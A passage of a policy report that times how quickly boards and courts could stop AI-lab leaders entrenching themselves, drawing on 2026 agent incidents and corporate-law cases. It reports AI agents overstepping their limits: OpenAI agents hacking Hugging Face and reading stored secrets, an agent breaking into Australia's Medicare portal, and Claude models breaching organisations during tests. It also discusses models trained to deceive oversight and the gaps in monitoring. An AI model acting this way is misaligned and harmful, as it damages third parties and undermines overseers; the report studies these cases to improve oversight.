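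Neither did OpenAI. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later an alert about activity inside OpenAI led its staff to investigate, and they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files. On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public the next day.

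OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents. Counting from May 26, when agents had reached the internet and staff had begun to notice, it took 55 days. The longer period shows how long a company can have an early sign without understanding it, though it doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI detected the July attack, which hadn't yet happened in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's finding that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI says that even after the July 5 alert, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the importance of the agents' messages.

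Similarly, an employee might notice on the first day that only four people can now use the newest model, but need weeks to work out what that means.

### Stopping the agents once OpenAI knew

OpenAI moved much faster after the alert of July 19, which came at 12:03 UTC. Responders began shutting down the active tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Few outside institutions could respond that quickly, but during those hours the agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A same-day response can still be too slow if the people or agents it is meant to stop are already inside the company's systems.

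Fully shutting down the models took longer. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the affected family of research models had stopped, and on July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On July 29, nine days after tracing the attack, it shut down another saved version from the same family, which it had missed because hardly anyone was using it. The shutdown took this long even though OpenAI wanted the models off and had every password it needed.

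The hypothetical example allows one day for compliance. If compliance took nine days, the best total would rise from 9 days to 17. A board or court might need less time, since cutting off one executive's access is simpler than finding every copy of a model. But leaders would know where to hide copies, and if they had done so, the board or court would need every copy found.

Checking what had happened also took time. With OpenAI's cooperation, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a 91-page review on August 26, 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack. OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the traffic in May and the alert in June, which matter most for judging how OpenAI handled the early signs. A recipient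 wouldn't need such a long review before freezing someone's access, but it would need to choose for itself which weeks to examine.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent was given an ordinary research task about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). When the agent couldn't get the data, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved internal files and unpublished statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

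Documents the Australian government gave to parliament let readers follow this case almost stage by stage. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Stage | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | June 19: the agent enters the portal | August 12, at the latest: OpenAI's security team records the breach | Up to 54 |
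| Reporting | August 12 | September 11: staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see OpenAI's email | 30 |
| Verification | September 11 | September 15: the agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 4 |
| Passing the news upward | September 15 | About September 19: the Prime Minister's office hears of it | 4 |

OpenAI emailed the government on September 10. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to June 18, the US date when it happened, which puts the notice 84 days later. The actual elapsed time was about 83 days. The news reached the Prime Minister's office around 92 days after the breach, long after the agent had finished its work in the portal.

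Detection took so long mainly because nobody was looking for the breach. OpenAI found it only when it searched old training and testing records, covering billions of runs, after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government's systems missed it too, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

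The delay in reporting is harder to excuse. OpenAI knew about the breach for about a month before telling anyone in Australia, and then wrote to a general address for security tips, which staff checked once a day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information. Australia's government has since said it will make immediate reporting compulsory, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*.

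Verification took only four days, including a weekend. But the agency was checking a specific technical claim about its own website, and the company responsible had described the weakness and offered to supply evidence. An official investigating a laboratory's chief executive would have to check claims about the laboratory's computers, probably while its lawyers objected.

### Anthropic, Google and searches of old records

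Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach was 91 to 120 days old when the public learned of it. At Google, a breach in May was confirmed in September, about four months later.

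Anthropic already had the evidence in its own files but didn't find it until it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth. OpenAI went public on July 21, so Anthropic took at most nine days to search the transcripts, find the first three incidents and announce them.

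A warning from an insider could have the same effect. Without one, an auditor would have to search all of a company's records for anything odd. If an engineer can say which day the chief executive's private runs began, the auditor need only search that week's logs. This saves time in verification as well as detection, provided the logs still exist and the auditor can get access to them.

### How guilty leaders would change these times

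The response times from 2026 probably understate how long it would take to stop a scheme that a laboratory's leaders were hiding. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records and eventually reported what they found. Leaders who were entrenching themselves would have reasons to slow the response at every stage. They would report nothing, and might delete the records or tell the security team that the project was confidential. The known cases are also ones that companies found and disclosed, so they leave out any misconduct that nobody has discovered yet.

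Routine monitoring wouldn't make up much of the difference. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag around 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them, or about one in 2,000.

But entrenchment should be easier to detect in one respect. No person directed the agents' steps in the Hugging Face attack, so there was no human accomplice who could have reported it beforehand. Any employee who helped the leaders in the access and loyalty cases could know on the first day, as could a director who received an unexpected resolution to sign. Either way, there would be no detection lag. More of the delay would then probably come from employees deciding whether to speak, and from the recipients of their reports trying to check them without the company's help.

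OpenAI says it has become faster since the summer. It now watches its models in real time during testing, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). If detection and reporting together took two days instead of 13 in the hypothetical example, the slowest total would fall from 31 days to 20. But such an alarm wouldn't go off if a chief executive's agents stayed inside the company and read only files he was allowed to see, and if it did go off, it would alert people who work for him.

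## Boards of directors

The directors are the only people inside a company with authority over its chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law would let either board dismiss its chief executive within a day or two of a warning. Boards rarely move that fast, and a dismissal can be reversed. OpenAI's chief executive was back in the job five days after its board dismissed him in November 2023.

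### How quickly a board may act

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the section sets no minimum notice for board meetings. Company bylaws usually do, and 24 or 48 hours is common for special meetings, which are held outside the regular calendar. Directors can join by telephone or video if all participants can hear one another.

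Unless the company's charter or bylaws set a different rule, a majority of the board's seats makes a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote), and a majority of the directors present decides. On a nine-seat board, five directors could meet by video and three of them could vote to withdraw the chief executive's access to a model. Bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the seats, and then three directors could meet and two of them could make that decision.

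Empty seats count towards the total used to calculate a board's quorum, so resignations can leave the board unable to act. In a Delaware case, Farley, the last director on a three-seat board, issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The court held that both acts were invalid because one director out of three is not a quorum. Directors who resign in protest at their chief executive's conduct could therefore leave too few colleagues to form a quorum and stop the executive.

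Directors can also act without meeting if they all consent in writing, which they can do by email. A chief executive who sits on the board can therefore block action against him by refusing to consent. A committee needs only the consent of its own members, and a board can give a committee most of its powers, though not the power to change the bylaws. A committee of three independent directors with these powers could freeze someone's access as soon as all three agreed by email.

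Section 142 of the same statute covers officers, including the chief executive. The bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses them, and the section doesn't require a reason, a hearing or a waiting period before the board removes one. Shareholders can't remove officers directly. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* describes a Delaware ruling that struck down a bylaw allowing shareholders to do so over the board's objection.

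The statute gives shareholders, rather than the board, the power to remove directors. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove any director without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders normally need cause, and if one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove him without cause. A chief executive who loses his job may therefore remain a director, with a vote and a right to notice of board meetings.

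The boards of large American listed companies usually meet seven or eight times a year, or roughly once every seven weeks. A warning held until the next regular meeting would be delayed by more than three weeks on average. Calling a special meeting would cut the delay to a day or two.

### Why boards usually take longer

Directors depend on the managers they supervise for information. The Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. That is sensible in an honest company, since no director could check everything personally. But a director who asks who is using the newest model will probably get the answer from someone who reports to the chief executive.

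Former directors of OpenAI have described this problem. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what the chief executive, Sam Altman, told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and another former director, said in a 2024 interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, according to Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*.

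According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered her testimony, report that she wasn't surprised that she hadn't heard about ChatGPT in advance, because she was used to the board knowing little.

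Most directors also have other jobs. In 2023 one OpenAI director ran the question-and-answer site Quora and another, Toner, worked at Georgetown University, according to Fortune (2023), which called the board small and inexperienced. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, said he hadn't dealt with Toner or McCauley often that year and didn't think either had attended every meeting in person. Directors like these might need several days just to understand a warning about a training run.

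Leaders may also sit on the board they answer to. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held two of its six seats, and Brockman was the chairman. Calling a special meeting in the normal way would have alerted both men. Sutskever sent his evidence only to the independent directors because he thought that if Altman learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

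### OpenAI in November 2023

Much of the evidence about the dismissal comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), so it never decided whether the directors' complaints about Altman were true. Altman denied being dishonest. Bret Taylor, who joined the board after Altman's return and became its chairman, testified that Altman had been open about his conflicts of interest, as reported in The Straits Times' *Musk’s failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. The witnesses were also describing events from more than two years earlier, and several had their own conduct to defend.

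Complaints about Altman had been building for a long time. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, wrote a list of his failings as a manager in September 2022 and apparently gave it to him directly (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but held back because he didn't think it could succeed until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got that majority when several directors left in quick succession.

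By October 2023 the directors were seriously discussing whether to dismiss Altman. Toner told the jury that the discussions began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said no single act had led to the decision, and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo, mostly from material Murati had given him, and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

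Hardly anyone checked the claims in Sutskever's memo. It accused Altman of lying about whether a new model needed a safety review, but Sutskever hadn't spoken to the executive whose advice Altman had supposedly misrepresented. He named several people the directors might want to interview, but knew of no attempt to interview them. Asked why he hadn't spoken to them himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He later called the process rushed, blamed the board's inexperience, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

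On November 16 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the Quora chief executive, signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. An ordinary Delaware company would have needed all six directors to sign. But Delaware law lets corporations without shareholders set different rules in their charters, and OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit of this kind. Its bylaws reportedly allowed a majority of directors to remove a colleague in writing without a meeting or warning. The majority was still fragile, because the board would have split three to three if one of the four had changed sides. Only weeks earlier, Sutskever had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave over an article she had written.

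OpenAI announced the dismissal on Friday, November 17, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

The executives demanded an explanation and, when the board was reluctant to give one, issued a 30-minute ultimatum, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. They also warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission to benefit humanity. He also said that the board briefly discussed merging with Anthropic that weekend and that Toner was the most supportive. She has disputed this. Marketing AI Institute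 quotes her as saying that she hadn't set up the call with Anthropic and didn't recall the other directors supporting a merger.

On Sunday the board again stood by its decision and replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire every employee. More than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to leave. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) puts the signatories at over 90% of the staff. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever had signed by Monday morning. Altman returned five days after his dismissal (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the dispute (Robison 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

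| Stage of the response | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and reporting | Murati writes down her complaints; Sutskever eventually takes his own to Toner | About a year |
| Verification and decision | The independent directors discuss dismissal and collect screenshots | Several weeks |
| Order | Four directors sign, and OpenAI announces the dismissal | One day |
| Compliance | Altman leaves, the staff revolt and he returns | Lasted five days |

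These were complaints about honesty and management, so the table doesn't measure how long it would take to detect entrenchment. It does show that the formal order was only a small part of the process. For months beforehand, the people with concerns didn't have the votes to issue it, and afterwards the directors couldn't keep it in force.

A proper investigation came only after Altman's return, when the new board appointed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, but that his conduct hadn't required his removal. The process took nearly four months with the company's cooperation.

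The failed dismissal may also have left OpenAI with less oversight than before. Rosie Campbell, who worked there on preparing for advanced AI, testified that she worried about the new directors because they lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. The Mendocino Voice reports that the company disbanded her team at the end of 2024.

### Why the dismissal didn't hold

One view is that a board has the legal authority to dismiss a chief executive but can't enforce the decision if staff and investors oppose it. OpenAI's investors had no vote on who ran the company, but Fortune (2023) observed that they provided its capital and that Microsoft could withhold the computing power its models needed. Almost the whole staff also threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman, so the directors risked controlling a company with almost no employees.

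That can't be true of boards in general, since many dismiss chief executives who never return. Another view is that this board failed because it gave no reasons. Its short statement left Altman's allies to supply their own explanation. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati wouldn't serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, but showed no interest in telling her team how much she had contributed to it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own choice would decide it.

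The two executives who knew most about the board's reasons both changed sides, which weakens this second explanation. In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", yet she still hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could undo the dismissal. Sutskever, who had written the memo, said he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Publishing the reasons might have won over some staff, but it wouldn't have removed the fear that OpenAI was about to collapse.

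Before announcing Altman's removal, OpenAI's directors needed a successor who would defend the decision in public and some idea of what Microsoft would do. Both were hard to get in secret, because anyone they approached might have told Altman. Consulting widely gives a chief executive time to react, but a board that consults nobody may find that nobody will carry out its orders. OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret until the announcement, but had too little support afterwards.

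A board dealing with entrenchment might have an easier time. Access logs showing that the chief executive had reserved the best model for himself would be more persuasive than screenshots of old arguments, and the researchers he had shut out would have their own reason to be angry. Staff would also have less reason to rebel over a three-week suspension of his access than over a dismissal. But he might still be popular, and employees who own shares would still worry about what those shares are worth.

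AI agents could make it easier or harder for a board to remove a chief executive. If agents do most of the work, a threat by staff to leave does less damage, which should help the board survive a revolt. But the agents might go on working for the dismissed chief executive if he or a loyal engineer kept control of their accounts. He might then need the support of only a few system administrators, rather than the hundreds of people Altman needed in 2023.

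### Who can remove whom today

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company and can appoint and remove that company's directors. The foundation also owns a large stake in the company. The Mendocino Voice valued the stake at about $200 billion in May 2026, citing an estimate that one of OpenAI's lawyers used at the trial. Altman sits on both boards, which had almost the same members when the new structure took effect. Anyone who took a warning to the foundation after the company's directors ignored it would therefore have reached mostly the same people.

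The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and didn't sit on the company's board. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, so it is the most promising place at OpenAI to send a warning about a dangerous product. But if a leader kept a model for himself, there would be no release to halt, and the committee would have to rely on its more general authority over safety and security. It is unclear whether that authority covers a chief executive's private use of a safe model.

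The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove some of its directors. Under the trust's original terms, the directors they elect eventually make up a majority of the board. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. If the directors refused to act on a warning, the trustees would have to replace some of them and wait for the new board to vote. This could take days if the trustees already had candidates who understood the company, or months if they had to find some.

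A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The company presents this as a safeguard in case the trust doesn't work as intended, and it would protect against foolish or corrupt trustees. But it also gives investors a formal version of the influence Microsoft had in 2023. The chief executive could ask them to take his side, and trustees who expected to lose might be reluctant to challenge him.

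Boards are weakest where the chief executive holds most of the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta and Musk does at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Their boards could dismiss them, but each man could then elect different directors.

In the Delaware case *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Vice Chancellor Laster, 2013), the board of a software company, Allegro, had replaced its chief executive, Eldon Klaassen. He held virtually all the common stock and a majority of the voting power. Klaassen signed a written consent that purported to remove two directors and fill three seats, then asked the court to declare that he was still chief executive. Each side disputed the validity of the other's actions, so the company had two rival claims to its leadership until a judge ruled.

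Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which could remove DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, or cut off his computing power without a shareholder vote. Oversight is weaker at the top of Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes.

| Laboratory | Who can dismiss its chief executive | Who can remove the directors | What could undo a dismissal |
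|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation | A change of heart at the foundation, or pressure from staff and investors |
| Anthropic | The board | The trust, for the directors it elects; shareholders, for the rest | A new board majority; shareholders can also rewrite the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly its two founders | The founders |
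| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, by replacing the directors |
| xAI | SpaceX | Musk | Musk, by replacing the directors |

### A willing board's first week

Suppose an engineer brings a credible warning to an independent director on a Monday, and most of the board is willing to act.

In the access case, the board could probably stop the leaders within two or three days. If it already has a committee of independent directors with power over model access, like those promised in the White House accord of September 2026, the committee could act that evening without telling the chief executive. Otherwise the director would have to call a special meeting, and the notice would warn the chief executive a day or two beforehand. The board should order his access withdrawn, his running copies stopped and the logs preserved. It should give these orders to a named security engineer and have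 someone from another team check the work. The check should include unused accounts and old versions, like the one OpenAI overlooked for nine days in July 2026. By Friday, outside investigators could be comparing the logs with the list of approved projects.

In the loyalty case, the board could limit the damage within a week but couldn't establish whether the model is loyal to anyone. It could halt the model's training, forbid staff from using it to build the next model and return the company to an older version. Investigators would need the training data and every saved copy of the model, and the directors should interview the engineers one at a time, before the engineers can agree on a story. The board also shouldn't use the suspect model to search the records or draft questions. Standard tests might find nothing wrong with a model trained to deceive, so passing them within the week wouldn't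 be a good reason to put it back into use. The directors would have to keep the freeze in place for weeks, despite staff complaints about working with an inferior model.

In the control case, the outcome depends on who has the votes. If the leaders need the board's approval, any director who objects can refuse to sign a written consent, and should stay on the board to protect its quorum. A majority could reject the new bylaws one day, dismiss the chief executive the next, and spend the rest of the week explaining the decision to staff, investors and the company's bank. It should have a replacement ready before it votes.

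A chief executive who personally holds a majority of the votes could replace the directors on the afternoon he hears of the warning. The directors could dismiss him first, but their replacements could reappoint him. In practice, the old board's best chance would be to have a lawyer ready to ask a judge that same day for an order preserving the status quo.

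## Courts and emergency injunctions

A judge can freeze a company's affairs within hours of a suspicious act. A Delaware judge did this for the directors of CBS in May 2018, then cancelled his order the next day. How soon a court acts and whether its order lasts depend mainly on who is suing, what they can prove immediately and whether the judge could repair the harm later.

### How an emergency case works in federal court

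An engineer who discovers her chief executive's private use of a model would usually lack standing to sue over it, so she would be a witness. The company could sue him if its board agreed. A shareholder could sue on the company's behalf, but must normally ask the board to sue first or show that asking would be pointless. In Delaware, a single director can go to court over who holds office or to see the company's records, but her seat alone doesn't entitle her to sue on its behalf.

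Federal courts hear only certain kinds of case, mainly those that arise under federal law or between citizens of different states. Most disputes over who runs a company arise under state law and go to state courts. However, a laboratory's board could use the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets a company sue someone who takes its trade secrets. These could include a model's weights. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can send officers to seize the copies without warning the person who has them, and must then hold a hearing within seven days.

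A judge who has to rule in days has no time for a trial and relies on witnesses' written statements, signed under penalty of perjury. The engineer would describe what she saw and when, and attach any access logs she had. Her statement would carry more weight than a second-hand account like Ilya Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's directors. The chief executive would then have to either swear that he had not reserved the model, and risk prosecution if the logs showed otherwise, or leave her account unanswered.

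Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs emergency orders. The fastest is a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until a hearing. A judge can issue one without notifying the other side, but only if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the other side could be heard. The plaintiff's lawyer must also explain in writing why the judge shouldn't require notice. An order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days, but the judge can extend it once for up to 14 more if there is good reason, or for longer if the restrained party agrees. That party can also ask the judge to lift the order after giving the plaintiff two days' notice.

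The plaintiff uses that time to seek a preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the other side and can bind it until the case is decided. The Supreme Court set the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008):

- the plaintiff is likely to win the case;
- she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours her;
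- the order is in the public interest.

Federal judges generally apply the same four factors to restraining orders. In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that the lower courts had been too lenient in accepting a mere possibility of irreparable harm. An insider trying to stop entrenchment can often show that such harm is possible but not that it is likely.

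The plaintiff may also have to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Judges can set the bond very low. But a laboratory with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in SB 53, takes in about $1.4 million a day, and most engineers and many nonprofits could not afford a bond covering even a week's lost revenue.

### Whom an order binds

An injunction binds the parties to a case. It also binds their officers, agents, employees and lawyers once they know about it, and outsiders who knowingly act in concert with them. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stopped 17 federal agencies from enforcing a ban on Anthropic's products. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* left out the Executive Office of the President because nobody had shown that it had done anything to carry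 out the ban, but the office still could not help the agencies get round the injunction.

The same rule can reach a laboratory's suppliers. Suppose a judge orders a chief executive to stop using a model, and the plaintiff's lawyer sends the order to the cloud company whose computers run the model. If the cloud company knowingly keeps the executive's private account running, it risks contempt of court. It doesn't become liable just by continuing its ordinary business with the laboratory, so the lawyer should identify the account as precisely as possible, or name the cloud company as a defendant. If the laboratory owns its data centres, there is no cloud company that can cut off access.

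A judge can hold someone who disobeys an injunction in contempt, and fine them for each day they disobey or jail them until they comply. But the plaintiff must first discover the breach and prove it, normally by clear and convincing evidence. A leader running a hidden copy of a model might therefore disobey an injunction for weeks without consequences.

A court order can still help by giving staff a reason to refuse. A system administrator who would otherwise struggle to refuse the chief executive can cite a federal judge's order forbidding the action. This protection weakens as AI agents take over the administrator's work, because a judge can't jail an agent. The judge would have to rely on the threat of jail to deter the few people who still control the agents' accounts.

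### Delaware's fast trial over who holds office

Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law covers rival claims to a company's leadership. A shareholder or director, or an officer whose position is in dispute, can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to decide whether an election, appointment, removal or resignation was valid. A judge decides the case without a jury in a summary proceeding, a quick trial on a narrow question.

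A removed director is an obvious plaintiff, and the documents used to remove her are usually the main evidence, but she has to act promptly. A court rejected Eldon Klaassen's claim to be chief executive of Allegro largely because he had gone along with his dismissal for months before challenging it.

A contested case may still take weeks or months, so the parties often agree on a status quo order or ask the judge for one. The order limits what the company may do while the court decides who validly controls it. It typically specifies who will run the company in the meantime and bars them from issuing shares, selling major assets or changing the bylaws without permission or advance notice.

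Status quo orders usually allow a company to carry on its ordinary business, which at an AI laboratory includes training models and running thousands of agents. Leaders who had seized the board could therefore obey a standard order while making the next model loyal to them. To prevent this, the lawyers seeking the order would have to ask for restrictions on access to particular models, on training and on moving weights, and would need technical advice within hours to draft them.

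A section 225 case also settles only who holds office. The judge might hear evidence that the leaders misused a model if it was relevant to how they won a vote, but wouldn't decide in the same case what they owed for it. And the procedure covers only Delaware corporations. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so a fight over Musk's control of xAI would fall under another state's rules.

### CBS v. National Amusements

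Shari Redstone controlled about 80% of the votes at CBS through her family's company, National Amusements, which owned only about 10% of the broadcaster's economic value. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which she also controlled. On Sunday, May 13, 2018, a committee of five independent directors decided the merger would be bad for the other shareholders. They feared she would replace them and push it through.

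Their defence was to have the board give new voting shares to every shareholder, including those whose existing shares had no votes. This would have cut National Amusements' share of the votes from about 80% to 17% without changing anyone's economic stake. The board would not issue the shares until the Delaware courts had ruled on the plan. But the board could not vote until Thursday, and Redstone could remove directors at any time before then.

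On Monday, May 14, 2018, CBS and five of its directors sued for a temporary restraining order to stop Shari Redstone from changing the board or the bylaws before they could act. About two hours later, the court scheduled a hearing for Wednesday afternoon. The Redstones filed their reply late on Tuesday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge hits pause on CBS-Redstone brawl, halting changes to CBS board*.

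About an hour before Wednesday's hearing, National Amusements told the court that it had changed CBS's bylaws by written consent. The board could now declare a dividend of new shares only if 90% of the directors approved it at two meetings held at least 20 business days apart. Approval therefore required 13 of the board's 14 votes, and three directors were Redstone's nominees. At the end of the hearing, the judge, Andre Bouchard, issued an interim order against further changes.

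The next day Bouchard refused the restraining order and cancelled the interim one. In his 17-page letter to the lawyers in *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al*, Bouchard (2018) accepted that the directors had a "colorable" claim, which in Delaware means little more than one that isn't frivolous. Each director had sworn to the complaint, while Redstone had declined to submit a sworn statement. But he found that they had not shown irreparable harm, because the court could later strike down the new bylaw, reinstate directors whom Redstone had wrongly removed, or provide a remedy for an unfair merger.

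Bouchard also gave weight to a controlling shareholder's right to defend her position. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), a Delaware court had criticised a board for secretly planning to issue shares that would destroy a controlling shareholder's majority, because the shareholder was entitled to a chance to stop it. Other Delaware rulings suggest that a board may dilute a controlling shareholder who is about to abuse his control. Bouchard recognised the tension between these rulings, since a board that must warn the shareholder may never get to act. But no court had granted the order CBS wanted, and he thought it would take a "truly extraordinary set of circumstances" to justify one.

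The board met that evening, and a majority approved the new shares but fell short of 90%. CBS then asked the court to invalidate the bylaw, arguing partly that securities rules required National Amusements to send shareholders information 20 days before the change took effect. The parties settled before trial. Kotler and McDonald, in *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV*, expect judges in later disputes to focus on reviewing what each side has done rather than restraining either in advance. Their law firm had represented National Amusements, but Bouchard's reasoning supports their reading.

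The court held a hearing two days after the suit was filed. That is very fast for a court, but Redstone needed only a signed consent, so she had plenty of time to put the bylaw in place before Bouchard ordered a freeze. Suing openly gave her the same reason to hurry that a request for access logs would give a laboratory's leaders.

His confidence in a later remedy has some support. Conrad Black, who controlled the newspaper publisher Hollinger International, adopted bylaws to undo a sale process he had agreed to, and a Delaware court struck them down in 2004. But striking down a bylaw restores control only if nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime, and sending a model's weights abroad is harder to reverse than most broadcasting decisions.

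### Anthropic v. Department of War

Anthropic's case shows how long an injunction can take when almost all the facts are public. The company had refused to let the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced, also on social media, that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes.

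| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | The President and Hegseth announce the ban | 0 |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives two letters designating it a supply chain risk | 5 |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues and asks for emergency relief | 10 |
| March 10 | Lin meets the lawyers to plan the case | 11 |
| March 17 to 20 | The two sides exchange written arguments | 18 to 21 |
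| March 24 | Hearing | 25 |
| March 26 | Lin grants an injunction but suspends it for seven days | 27 |
| April 2 | Earliest date the injunction can take effect | 34 |

Anthropic had asked for both a temporary restraining order and an injunction. Lin treated the request as one for a preliminary injunction, to give the government time to respond and the court more evidence. She still ruled 17 days after Anthropic sued.

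Anthropic's case was unusually easy to document. The company could show the judge the two social media posts and the letters. Its executives swore that three deals worth more than $180 million in total had collapsed, and that over 100 business customers had asked about the designation. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". The government also filed an internal memo that described Anthropic as dealing with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo helped persuade Lin that officials were punishing the company for speaking out.

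Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could ask an appeals court to intervene, and Anthropic didn't object. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) gave the government until April 6, 38 days after the President's directive, to certify that it had complied. Anthropic's bond was only $100. A board whose chief executive was copying a model's weights could hardly agree to a seven-day delay, and its lawyer would have to explain why even a day was too long.

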